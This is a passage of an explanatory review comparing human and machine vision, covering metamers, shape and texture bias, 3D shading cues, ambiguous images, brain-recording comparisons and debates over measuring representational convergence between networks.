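On this account, people and machines differ partly in what they detect, and different machines may detect the same things. Networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar patterns, which would explain why an image made to fool one network often fools another. Metamers made for one network, by contrast, mostly do not carry over to others. However, a pattern that helps a network recognize cats need not be a property of cats. It might come from the way cameras, websites or image files process the kinds of picture in which cats tend to appear.

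People may also be somewhat sensitive to these patterns. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second, and the alterations made people more likely to give the answer they were designed to produce. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if neither contained one. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel's value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

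These effects on people are small. A person who leans slightly towards one of two nearly identical pictures still sees a vase of flowers, whereas a network may confidently label the same picture a cat. But the experiments show that human vision has at least some access to the information networks use. Part of the difference is how much weight people and networks give to the same faint signal.

Adversarial training, a defence against adversarial examples, also makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise. The trainer repeatedly alters images to fool the network and teaches it to label them correctly. Feather and colleagues found this benefit in every vision network trained this way, though people still recognised far fewer metamers than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. These results fit the idea that ordinary training rewards patterns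 people cannot see, but that idea does not fully explain them. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attack best did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network, were about equally resistant, but people recognised one version's metamers much better than the other's.

### Shape and texture

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker and colleagues (2018) gave VGG-19, a standard network of the time, 40 silhouettes of objects, each filled with the surface of another object. The network's first answer matched the shape in only 5 cases. On average, the correct shape ranked 209th among its 1,000 possible answers. Researchers had at first assumed that networks recognised objects by their shape, as people do.

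Baker and colleagues then separated the overall shape of an object from the small pieces of its outline. When they rearranged the overall shape but kept the pieces, people's accuracy fell to 28% but the networks gave the same labels. When they altered only the small-scale details of the outline, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. The networks had apparently learned something about edges but little about how those edges fit together.

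Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues created the best-known images of this kind, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). People named the shape almost every time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, while four networks more often named the texture. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) gives the share of texture choices as between 57.1% and 82.8%, depending on the network.

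Those networks are now old, but newer ones still have trouble with shape. In September 2026 a team led by Mugihiko Kato and Biyu He of New York University published a study in the journal *iScience* comparing more than 200 networks with people. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a report in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, the researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became plain black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no visible outline. A third kind filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner detail but removed the large outline.

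None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. When recognition depended on the silhouette alone, the networks were consistently less accurate than people. This seems to conflict with Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, described earlier, in which most models were more accurate than people. That test used different pictures and included large commercial systems, so either the images or the models could explain the difference. The *iScience* study therefore does not show that all AI systems in 2026 are poor at silhouettes.

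Another experiment removed parts of the outline. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. They took pictures from 12 everyday categories, including bananas and shovels, and broke the outlines into short lines or dots. People saw the most fragmented versions first, then increasingly complete ones. To recognise a heavily fragmented banana, a viewer has to join separate marks into a single curve, a process vision scientists call contour integration.

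People and networks both scored perfectly on the original colour photographs. On the fragmented versions, people were right about 20% to 80% of the time, depending on how much of the outline was left. Most networks stayed only slightly above the 8% expected from guessing, however much was left, and every network scored far below people. Some networks struggled even with complete outlines. Both people and some networks did better with lines than with dots, so those networks were at least somewhat sensitive to the direction of the fragments.

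A network's success with fragments seemed to have little to do with how well it recognised objects in general. This matters for timing because a network can become more accurate without becoming more like people in this respect. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, similarly say that the reliance on texture has persisted despite a dramatic increase in scale.

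People also grow up with cartoons, diagrams and line drawings, whereas a network trained on ImageNet learns almost entirely from photographs, so part of the difference may come from unfamiliar material. Doshi (2025) found that standard networks do not join contours as people do but can learn to with further training, and Lu (2025) obtained a near-human shape bias by imitating how infants' eyesight develops. But experience with drawings cannot fully explain human skill, because children have had much less of it. Temple University (2025) describes a comparison in which Vlad Ayzenberg and colleagues found that children as young as three had extremely robust perceptual abilities, and that human vision needs far less data than current AI.

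### Shape in three dimensions

A silhouette shows only an object's outer edge. It leaves out shading and the shadows that one part of the object casts on another, which give clues to its three-dimensional form. Experiments with silhouettes could therefore exaggerate networks' difficulty with shape by removing clues that the networks would otherwise use.

In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) tested this with computer models of 100 objects in ten categories, including elephants, mugs and telephones. They rendered each object from 12 angles and covered every view with each of 100 textures taken from photographs, which produced 120,000 images. They then made a second set of 120,000 without shading or shadows, so that an elephant covered in butterfly wing, which had visible folds and a rounded body in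 the first set, became a flat, patterned outline.

The researchers tested five networks on these images. Three were versions of ResNet-50, one trained in the usual way and two in ways meant to increase shape bias. The other two were vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. In the first experiment, 125 students named the shapes of 160 objects and then the textures of another 160.

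People named the shapes much more accurately than any network did, with or without shading. But shading narrowed the gap and made the networks less likely to answer by texture. Earlier tests with flat silhouettes may therefore have somewhat understated how much networks use shape.

The comparison is not quite even, because the students were told to name the shape and ignore the texture, while the networks had no instructions and could give only one answer per image. A network that correctly identified the butterfly wing scored zero for the elephant. The networks' scores therefore reflect which clue they relied on as well as how well they could recognise shapes.

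The second experiment avoids most of this difficulty because it concerns when shading helps. In it, 131 students named shapes seen from typical angles, such as the front or side, or from unusual ones, such as behind. Shading helped people mainly with the unusual angles, where the outline alone may not show, for example, an elephant's trunk, but it helped networks most with typical angles. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, whereas the networks treat it as one more surface pattern, which is most useful when the picture resembles their training images.

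A very different kind of network has closed a related gap. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks that learn from sequences of images showing a scene from several viewpoints, along with data on how the camera moved. A child walking round a table receives similar information. In the test, all but one of several pictures show the same object from different angles, and the task is to find the odd one out. Matching colours or textures is not enough, because an object may look different from another side.

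Standard vision networks do much worse than people on this test. The multi-view networks are the first to match people's accuracy without any training on the task, in a comparison with 350 people. Signals read out from the networks also predicted which items people got wrong and how long they took to answer. These predictions are more informative about perceptual divergence than the matching accuracy, because shared difficulties are better evidence of a similar method.

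The two studies are compatible. Cutler's networks learned to name objects in single photographs, while Bonnen's learned how views of a scene relate to each other. A network could also match three-dimensional shapes well but still use texture to name them. Together, the results suggest that weak three-dimensional perception comes from a particular kind of training and is not a fixed property of machines. They also give some support to the view that perception depends on what a system senses and does, because Bonnen's networks, like animals, had information about movement, and their perception of shape became more humanlike.

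### Ambiguous pictures and an illusion

The experiments so far mostly use pictures with a right answer. Another approach uses pictures with two reasonable interpretations and compares where people and machines place the boundary between them. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* with a modern version of the duck–rabbit, a nineteenth-century drawing that people can see as either animal.

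Researchers used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. The program converts a phrase into a list of numbers before drawing it, so the researchers could blend the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in any proportion. They made 300 pictures in which the share of rabbit ranged from 30% to 70%. People had to choose "duck" or "rabbit" for each picture. Eight ImageNet classifiers gave probabilities for all their categories, which the researchers combined into a single probability of "rabbit".

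They then fitted the same curve to both sets of answers:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(α − m)])

Here α is the share of rabbit in the blend, m is the value of α at which "duck" and "rabbit" are equally likely answers, and β is how abruptly the answers change around that point. Suppose that β is 20 for both a person and a classifier, so they are equally decisive, but that m is 0.5 for the person and 0.4 for the classifier. Given a blend with 45% rabbit, the person would answer "rabbit" about 27% of the time and the classifier about 73% of the time, because they put the boundary in different places.

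In the experiment, people's boundary was close to an even blend, while the classifiers needed less rabbit in the blend to answer "rabbit". Most classifiers also switched more abruptly from one answer to the other. A second series, from elephant to rabbit, showed a similar but smaller difference in the boundary. The classifiers behaved much like each other despite their different designs, and one modelled on the primate visual system was no closer to people than the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that training data and goals may matter more than design.

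People's boundary between duck and rabbit was closer to an even blend, but that does not make their perception more accurate. The scale comes from CLIP, another neural network, so its midpoint is not a correct answer. People may have switched less abruptly than the classifiers because they get tired and give inconsistent answers during a long experiment. The shift in the boundary is evidence that people and classifiers group images differently, but the difference is modest, because both moved smoothly from duck to rabbit as the blend changed.

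After someone watches steady motion in one direction, a stationary object appears displaced in the opposite direction. *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes how Elizaveta Yakubovskaya, Kohitij Kar and colleagues at York University in Canada tested whether machines show this illusion. People reported the shift, and in macaque monkeys the position encoded by neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, moved in the same direction, but the positions encoded in standard vision networks did not move.

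A network that processes each image separately keeps no record of what it saw a moment earlier, so it cannot adapt to motion. This is a real difference from human perception, in which what a person sees now depends on what came before, but it comes from a missing mechanism rather than from anything strange the networks have learned. A network that processed video and adjusted its responses over time might show the illusion. The York team argues that AI designed to work with people should have responses that depend on what it saw earlier, although a machine that has to report where an object really is could do better without the illusion.

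### From altered images to ordinary scenes

Most of these experiments use drastic alterations, and people and machines may resemble each other more when the changes are mild. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the benchmark of altered photographs by Geirhos and colleagues, described earlier, to examine how agreement between people and machines changes as pictures become harder to recognise.

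A given amount of blur is hard to compare with a given amount of noise. Xu and colleagues therefore ranked each alteration by how much it reduced human accuracy:

Δ = (average score on altered images − average score on unaltered images) / spread of scores on unaltered images

The score is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so accuracies of 73% and 95% correspond to scores of about 1 and 3. If the spread on unaltered images were 0.5, an alteration that reduced accuracy from 95% to 73% would have a Δ of (1 − 3) / 0.5 = −4. The 65 combinations of alteration and strength fell into four groups, from pictures that gave people almost no difficulty to pictures they could not recognise at all. The researchers left the last group out of their comparisons, because the answers of two observers who are both guessing don't show how either of them sees.

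Researchers measured error consistency and how often two observers gave the same wrong answer. Models trained on pictures together with text were the most humanlike on both moderately and severely altered images. Convolutional networks, an older design that looks for the same small patterns all over an image, were closer to people than vision transformers were when the alterations were moderate, but the transformers were closer when the alterations were severe. Under strong blur or noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero.

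One explanation is that shape and texture still agree in a moderately altered picture, so a network that relies on texture makes many of the same mistakes as a person who relies on shape. Stronger alterations destroy the texture, and the resemblance disappears. If that is right, a network that resembles people on fairly clear pictures may not resemble them on harder ones. At both levels of difficulty, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, although some came close to giving the same wrong answers as people when alterations were moderate.

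Xu's most humanlike models were CLIP and BLIP, which are years older than the multimodal systems people now use. Feather's, Cutler's and Hu's teams did not test systems that answer questions in words. Testing such systems with metamers is difficult because making a metamer requires access to a model's internal activity and weights, which companies usually keep private. Anyone can show a commercial system a silhouette, as Athreya and Malladi did. Their results suggest that conclusions about the accuracy of older image classifiers may not apply to these systems, but it is much less clear whether the systems' invariances are any more humanlike.

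Laboratory images also don't show how often differences in perception affect a network's answers in everyday life. A network that calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant may rarely confuse the two animals in a zoo, because real cats do not have elephant skin. Noise that a network treats as a bear is even less likely to turn up by accident. An image made up of 150,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values, can take 256 to the power of 150,000 forms, and cameras produce only a minute fraction of them. But someone could still create such an image deliberately to deceive the network.

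Most of these experiments also remove things found in ordinary scenes, where an object usually has a background, other objects around it and a history of movement, and people can look again or move closer. Some of this extra information could hide a difference in perception. For example, a network that cannot recognise a boat by its outline may still identify it from the water. But relying on context could also expose a difference when the boat is on a trailer in a car park.

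Agreement on the label can also hide other differences. Two observers may both recognise a street with a parked car, while only one notices that the car has a broken window. In most of the experiments, observers give only a single category, so the results reveal little about what else each observer notices. Natural photographs in which the usual clues conflict, such as a hairless cat, a lorry lying on its side or a road in fog, would better show where people and machines differ outside the laboratory.

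## Comparisons of internal representations and brain recordings

Two observers can give the same answer for different reasons, so researchers also compare how observers process an image before they answer. Studying this in people requires either a very large number of judgements or recordings of brain activity.

### The properties behind similarity judgements

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the reasons behind odd-one-out choices by people and machines. The human choices were the THINGS choices described earlier. For machines, they mainly used VGG-16, a standard network from 2014 trained on ImageNet, and simulated 20 million choices from its responses to 13 photographs of each object. As before, they found the most similar pair and took the remaining object as the odd one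 out, measuring similarity with the 4,096 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer.

The odd-one-out choices come without reasons, so the researchers inferred which properties of the objects could explain them. They gave every object a list of scores and adjusted the scores until they predicted the choices as well as possible. Each score measures how strongly the object has one property, called a dimension. To make the dimensions easier to interpret, the researchers allowed no negative scores, so that one property could not cancel out another, and kept most scores close to zero, because a typical object has only a few notable properties. They started with 150 dimensions and dropped those that applied to hardly any objects, which left 68 for people and 70 for the network.

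The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way humans do?* (2025) gives a guitar, an elephant and a chair as an example of a set of three. Suppose the guitar scores 1 for "wooden" and 1 for "musical", the chair 0.8 for "wooden" and 1 for "furniture", and the elephant 1.5 for "animal". To find how similar two objects are, multiply their scores on each dimension and add up the results. The guitar and chair get 0.8, and the elephant gets 0 with either of them. The predicted probability that someone picks the elephant is

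e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0 + e^0) ≈ 0.53

and the guitar and chair have a probability of about 0.24 each. Without the "wooden" dimension, all three would be equally likely, so this choice depends on the guitar and chair both being made of wood. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time in this way to find which of them mattered most for each choice.

Two experts rated every dimension without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They labelled it visual if it concerned appearance, such as "round" or "green", semantic if it concerned what a thing is or what people know about it, such as "food" or "technology", and otherwise mixed or unclear. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, with only a few mixed. VGG-16 and four other networks had larger shares of visual and mixed dimensions. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, also leaned towards visual dimensions,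 but less strongly.

Even dimensions that seemed to match differed. The network had one that looked like "animal", but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high. Cages may have scored high because they often appear in photographs of animals. The researchers had already checked the network's dimensions with the usual methods, such as finding which parts of an image raised a score and generating new images that scored as high as possible, and the results fitted the labels people had given. Only the comparison with people's dimensions exposed the mismatch, so a network's category can include strange members even when its label fits most examples.

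Similarities between objects in the human data had a correlation of 0.55 with those in the network's data, so each set accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. The best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, and the other pairs had lower correlations. In many cases, people and the network made the same choice on the odd-one-out test based on very different dimensions, so the share of matching choices can overstate how alike their groupings are.

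The comparison involves more than perception. Participants could look at a guitar and think about music, whereas VGG-16 had learned only to name what was in a photograph. Mahner and colleagues say it remains open whether people also rely mainly on visual features when they first recognise an object, before they judge what it resembles. The results are good evidence that people and these networks group objects by different properties, but weaker evidence that they see the objects differently.

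### Sensitivity to faint patterns

Unlike judgements about guitars and elephants, some tests involve no objects at all. Vision scientists have long measured how faint stripes of different widths can be before people stop seeing them. People are most sensitive to patterns with two to four pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of the visual field (a degree is roughly the width of a little finger held at arm's length). Finer stripes are harder to see, largely because the optics of the eye blur them. Very broad stripes are also harder to see, because the visual system partly discounts gradual changes in brightness, which usually come from the lighting.

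Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, ran tests of this kind on 45 models. Most were foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of images and then adapted to many tasks. They wanted to know which features of human sight come from the visual world and which come from the eye. If a network trained only on photographs develops the same sensitivities as people, the photographs are the likely cause.

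They gave each model a plain grey image and the same image with a faint striped patch, and measured the difference between the two representations:

S = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

S is the angle between the two lists of numbers, divided by 180 degrees. An S of 0 means the model responds identically to both images, and an angle of 18 degrees gives an S of 0.1. The models received no training for the task, but the researchers had to let them accept finer gradations of brightness than ordinary image files can store, because the rounding in such files is often larger than the faintest contrast people can see.

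If a model had human sensitivity, S would reach the same small value at exactly the contrast where people start to see the stripes, whatever their width. No model did this. DINOv2, a self-supervised model, and the image encoder of Stable Diffusion came closer to the human pattern, as both were most sensitive to stripes of intermediate width. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, responded very irregularly as the width changed. The models also did not reproduce the human tendency to see broad coloured stripes relatively better than fine ones.

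Many models resembled people in being less sensitive to broad stripes. Ignoring gradual changes in light helps people and machines alike to recognise a cup in both sun and shade. All the models lost sensitivity faster than people do as images got darker. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because training photographs are mostly well exposed and contain little detail in their dark areas.

The models matched people most closely in contrast masking, the tendency of one pattern to hide another, as when faint stripes disappear against a busy background. Larger differences remained in the other tests, including one of contrast constancy, the tendency of clearly visible stripes to look about equally strong to people whether they are fine or broad. Because of this constancy, an object does not seem to fade as someone walks away from it. DINOv2 was the closest to people overall.

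The mixed results fit Bosch and colleagues' argument that perception reflects both the world and the observer's body. Models tend to share human traits that help any observer deal with changing light, and to lack those that come from the lens and the retina. Because a digital image has no fixed size on a retina, the researchers assumed 60 pixels per degree, typical for a modern monitor. A different choice would have shifted each model's results towards finer or broader stripes, but would not have made an irregular response regular.

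### Predicting the network from the brain

Neural predictivity measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recordings from a brain. A network can score high and still contain a great deal that the brain lacks. Suppose a network has only three internal features, which respond to rounded outlines, fur, and a faint grain that certain cameras leave in photographs. Suppose also that every recorded neuron responds to some combination of outlines and fur. The network's features would predict all the neurons perfectly, because the fitted formula can give the grain feature a weight of zero, and the score would not show that this feature exists.

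Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar at York University therefore also ran the prediction in the other direction. *Reverse Predictivity*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, measures how well the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques predicts each internal feature of a network. In the example, the neurons would predict the first two features but not the third.

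An earlier conference abstract from the same project, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in two monkeys. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 1,320 images of ten kinds of objects, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, against natural or indoor backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same kinds of objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic versions.

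Networks with high scores in the usual direction accounted for about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. In the reverse direction, the neurons failed to predict many of those networks' features. The missing features might be in neurons that nobody recorded, since 288 sites cover a tiny part of the brain. Muzellec and Kar found some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. When they used one monkey's neurons to predict the other's, the predictions worked equally well in both directions. If sparse recording were the only cause, some of each monkey's neurons should also have been unpredictable from the other's. The features could still exist in another part of the brain, or in a form that a simple formula cannot extract.

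The researchers divided the networks' features into common ones, which could be predicted well from the neurons' activity, and unique ones, which could not. The common features were also better at predicting how people and monkeys behaved in object recognition tasks. This links the unique features to differences between the networks' behaviour and that of people and monkeys. It does not prove that the networks' answers depend on the unique features, some of which may be by-products of training with little effect.

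Kar expects the difference between networks and primate brains to widen and compound unless researchers correct it. The recordings alone cannot show a trend, but according to Dodaro (2026) in *CIAN Seminars*, Muzellec said in a talk that increasing model capacity made models better at predicting neural responses, while neural responses became worse at predicting the models' units.

Another mismatch concerns specialised brain areas. The human visual cortex has regions that respond mainly to faces, to bodies or to places, and networks contain individual features that seem to do the same. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* (2026) tested whether these features explain why networks predict activity in the corresponding regions. The researchers refitted the prediction without any of the category-selective features, then with only those features. The selective features were neither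 necessary nor sufficient for the prediction, so a network can predict activity in the brain's face region without having anything that works like a face region.

### Texture as the source of the match

Networks may predict brain responses accurately without having the brain's features for faces and bodies. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026), published in August, attributes the match between networks and brains to texture. The paper's starting point is that networks that recognise objects more accurately do not reliably predict brain responses better, although researchers have taken networks' success at these predictions as evidence that networks and brains recognise objects in the same way.

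An earlier experiment shows how the idea can be tested. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) used three versions of each of 200 photographs. The first was the original, and the second showed only the object, cut out from its background. For the third, a program measured which small visual features tended to occur together in the photograph, regardless of where, and generated a new image with the same statistics. The new image keeps the surface textures of the original but contains no recognisable object.

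Fifty-seven people saw each of these images for a tenth of a second while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers gave the same images to five networks. For each pair of images, they calculated how much the brain responses differed and how much the network's responses differed, then fitted a formula to predict the brain difference from the network difference. They tested the formula on 15 people and 100 images left out of the fitting.

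A network given the scrambled texture version of a photograph predicted the EEG recordings of people viewing the original almost as well as a network given the original. The match was strongest when both the people and the network received the scrambled version. All five networks, including a vision transformer, gave this result. Most of the similarity between the networks and the EEG recordings therefore seems to have remained when scrambling removed the object.

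EEG sums the activity of huge numbers of neurons and may detect responses to texture more easily than responses to form. The program that generated the textures also used VGG-19, which is closely related to one of the tested networks, so it may have preserved exactly the information such networks use. The 2024 experiment is not conclusive on its own, but the August 2026 finding agrees with it.

This finding can be reconciled with the experiments on pictures of cats with elephant skin, in which people named the shape and networks often named the texture. The visual cortex may carry a good deal of information about texture that people do not rely on when they name an object, and Loke and colleagues cite earlier studies that found texture-like representations of objects there. If so, a network could match much of the activity in the visual cortex and still lack whatever people use to put the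 parts of a shape together. High neural predictivity would then be poor evidence that a machine recognises things as people do.

Networks may not even judge textures as people do. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took the same kind of texture statistics from a varied set of networks and tested how well the statistics captured human perception of textures. They found a mismatch, as the title indicates.

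### Measuring agreement between machines

The convergence hypothesis predicts that networks' representations will become more alike as the networks improve. To test this, Huh and colleagues gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model represented the same items as similar. For each item, they found its nearest neighbours in one model's representation and measured the fraction that were also among its nearest neighbours in the other's. If a picture of a terrier has ten nearest neighbours in each model and three are the same, the overlap for that picture is 0.3. The average overlap across all items rose as the models became more capable.

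Other researchers have used measures that take in every similarity at once. The most common is linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment. For n images, each network yields a table with n rows and n columns, in which the entry for two images is the dot product of their representations after subtracting the average representation. If the two networks' tables are A and B, then

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

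where each sum covers the whole table. CKA is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other. It seems natural to assume that two unrelated networks would score about 0, but they can score far higher.

Suppose two unrelated networks each represent 1,000 images, with each image as a list of 1,000 random numbers that have an average of 0 and a typical size of 1. The dot product of an image with itself is the sum of 1,000 squares, or about 1,000. For two different images, positive and negative products mostly cancel out, leaving a value of around 32 (√1,000) or −32. Each network's table of dot products has 1,000 large entries on its diagonal, whose squares add up to about 1 billion, and almost a million small entries elsewhere, whose squares also add up to about 1 billion.

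The large entries are in the same places in both tables because every image resembles itself, so they add 1 billion to the top of the fraction. The small entries are unrelated and contribute almost nothing. CKA is therefore about 1 billion divided by 2 billion, or 0.5, even though the two networks share no information.

The expected score for random representations with d numbers per image is about d / (n + d). It would be 0.09 with 100 numbers and 0.8 with 4,000. The numbers in a real network are partly redundant, which lowers this baseline but does not remove it. Larger networks usually use more numbers per image, so they can appear to converge merely because they are larger.

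Neighbour overlap is much less vulnerable. If an image has ten neighbours among 999 other images in each of two unrelated networks, each neighbour in the first network has a 10 in 999 chance of also being a neighbour in the second. The expected overlap is about 0.01, however many numbers each network uses to represent an image.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often do not know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. That score tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

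### What remains after correction

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* deals with both problems by measuring chance directly. The researchers shuffle the items for one network, so that its response to a picture of a dog may be paired with the other network's response to a caption about a train. They repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. From the results they choose a threshold that chance rarely exceeds, then rescale the original score:

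calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Any score below the threshold becomes 0. If the threshold is 0.52 for CKA, a score of 0.6 falls to 0.17. If it is 0.012 for neighbour overlap, a score of 0.2 falls only to 0.19.

After this correction, CKA and similar measures mostly stopped rising with model size, but neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained well above chance. The models agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far away those neighbours were. The researchers therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on which items are near each other rather than on a complete map of reality.

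Two replies followed within months. In September 2026, Junwon You, Mihyun Jang and colleagues pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the correction had compared measures that differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole layout and depends on them, so either difference could explain the contrast in results. They added a measure that covers the whole layout but ignores exact distances. It is the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the items together with the smallest total length.

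This overlap also rose with model capacity after calibration. The team then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight if the two networks disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

where a and b are the lengths in the two networks, each relative to that network's typical longer distances, and τ sets the tolerance. As the tolerance became stricter, the scores fell and stopped rising with capacity, for neighbours and trees alike. They concluded that networks converge on which things are related, both nearby and across the whole layout, but much less on distances.

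The stricter settings penalize even small differences heavily. With a τ of 1, a link that is 10% longer in one network keeps about 91% of its weight. With a τ of 0.01, the middle setting, it keeps less than 0.01%, and even a 1% difference removes almost two-thirds of the weight. The result shows that distances do not match closely across networks, but they could still match roughly.

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the disagreement came mostly from using tests of different strength. Huh and colleagues' idealised learners would agree on every distance, which is the most demanding test available, but the evidence for the hypothesis came from neighbour overlap, one of the least demanding. Two networks can easily pass the neighbour-overlap test without agreeing on every distance.

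Shi and colleagues also criticised both earlier corrections. About 88% of the tree links that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap. The models shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but this sharing has not been shown to increase with model size.

They object to the first correction because calibrating the best score out of many layers can itself remove a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the trend in CKA with model size was 0.68 before calibration, meaning that larger models agreed more with vision models, and −0.85 afterwards. The researchers could predict this drop from each model's features separately, without knowing how well the models agreed, which suggests that the method caused much of it. When they compared fixed layers instead, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibration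 did not reverse the trend. It is therefore still undecided whether networks converge on an overall layout.

Even neighbour overlap depends on the number of items. A third study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap collapses on much larger collections. In a collection of a thousand photographs, a terrier's ten nearest neighbours may include dogs of every kind. In a collection of millions, they might all be terriers in a similar pose, and two networks could easily differ in which ten are closest. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stayed nearly stable if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so at least part of the collapse occurs because ten neighbours are a smaller share of a larger collection. Networks seem to be more consistent in placing a terrier near other dogs than in which dogs they place closest to it.

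Another approach is to look for features that networks share. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with different designs and training tasks, and found that some recurred across networks. The recurring dimensions included simple image statistics and more meaningful properties of objects, and they occurred in both early and late layers. This supports a limited form of convergence, in which networks share a core set of features but each also has its own.

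Networks could agree firmly about which items are neighbours and still not group them as people do. For example, two networks could both place huskies next to wolves, as people would, but arrange the larger groups by colour and outline, whereas people arrange them by meaning.

### Whether the best-fitting model is the right one

Researchers rarely expect a network's raw numbers to match brain recordings or people's judgements, so in most comparisons they fit a formula that converts one into the other, then rank the networks by how well the converted numbers predict new data. A more flexible formula gives better predictions, but it may also make it harder to tell which network was most like people to begin with.

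Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with a simulation in which they knew the right answer. They fitted each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices. The fitting could rescale and mix the numbers in a network's representation in any proportions, which requires a million adjustable weights for a network with 1,000 numbers per image. They also added enough randomness to make each network's choices as variable as people's.

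They then used one of the 20 networks in place of people. It generated a set of artificial choices, and all 20 networks, including that one, started again from their original representations and predicted the choices. If the method works, the network that generated the choices should predict them best. The researchers repeated this with each network as the generator and with different sets of images, for a total of 600 simulations at each amount of data.

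More data helped at first, but even with millions of choices, the method identified the right network less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. It regularly picked certain networks when another was right. The errors came mainly from the fitting, which changed the arrangement of the representations so much that it blurred the differences between networks. Networks whose fitted representations varied in more independent ways also tended to cause errors.

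The simulation was easier than a real study in one respect, because the right answer was always among the candidates. No existing network works exactly like a person, so a real study can at best identify the closest of several wrong models. Avitan and Golan point out that in an earlier comparison using the same human data, two quite different networks tied for first, one trained to match pictures with text and the other to assign labels.

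These doubts apply less to the result from Mahner and colleagues, who took VGG-16's choices from its original representation without first fitting it to people. Avitan and Golan consider a good match unlikely to arise by chance under those conditions. The doubts are more serious for rankings based on neural predictivity, which depend on fitting. Avitan and Golan did not simulate brain recordings, whose noise is difficult to imitate, so we don't know how often such rankings pick the wrong model.

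One remedy is to choose or design test images on which rival models' predictions differ as much as possible, so that people's responses can rule some of the models out. A review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte recommends this approach, according to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026). The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a stricter test by researchers at Harvard. They had each model generate images meant to control precisely how strongly neurons fired, then showed the images to monkeys while recording from the brain. Several leading models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well performed differently on this test.

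## Studies of whether the gap grows as models improve

Most of the comparisons so far show how far apart people and machines are at one moment. To find out whether the distance is growing, researchers compare many networks, from weak to strong, to see whether the stronger ones are further from people. "Stronger" can mean more accurate, larger or trained on more data. The answer depends partly on which of these the researchers choose and partly on how they measure closeness to people.

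### Early signs that the gap was closing

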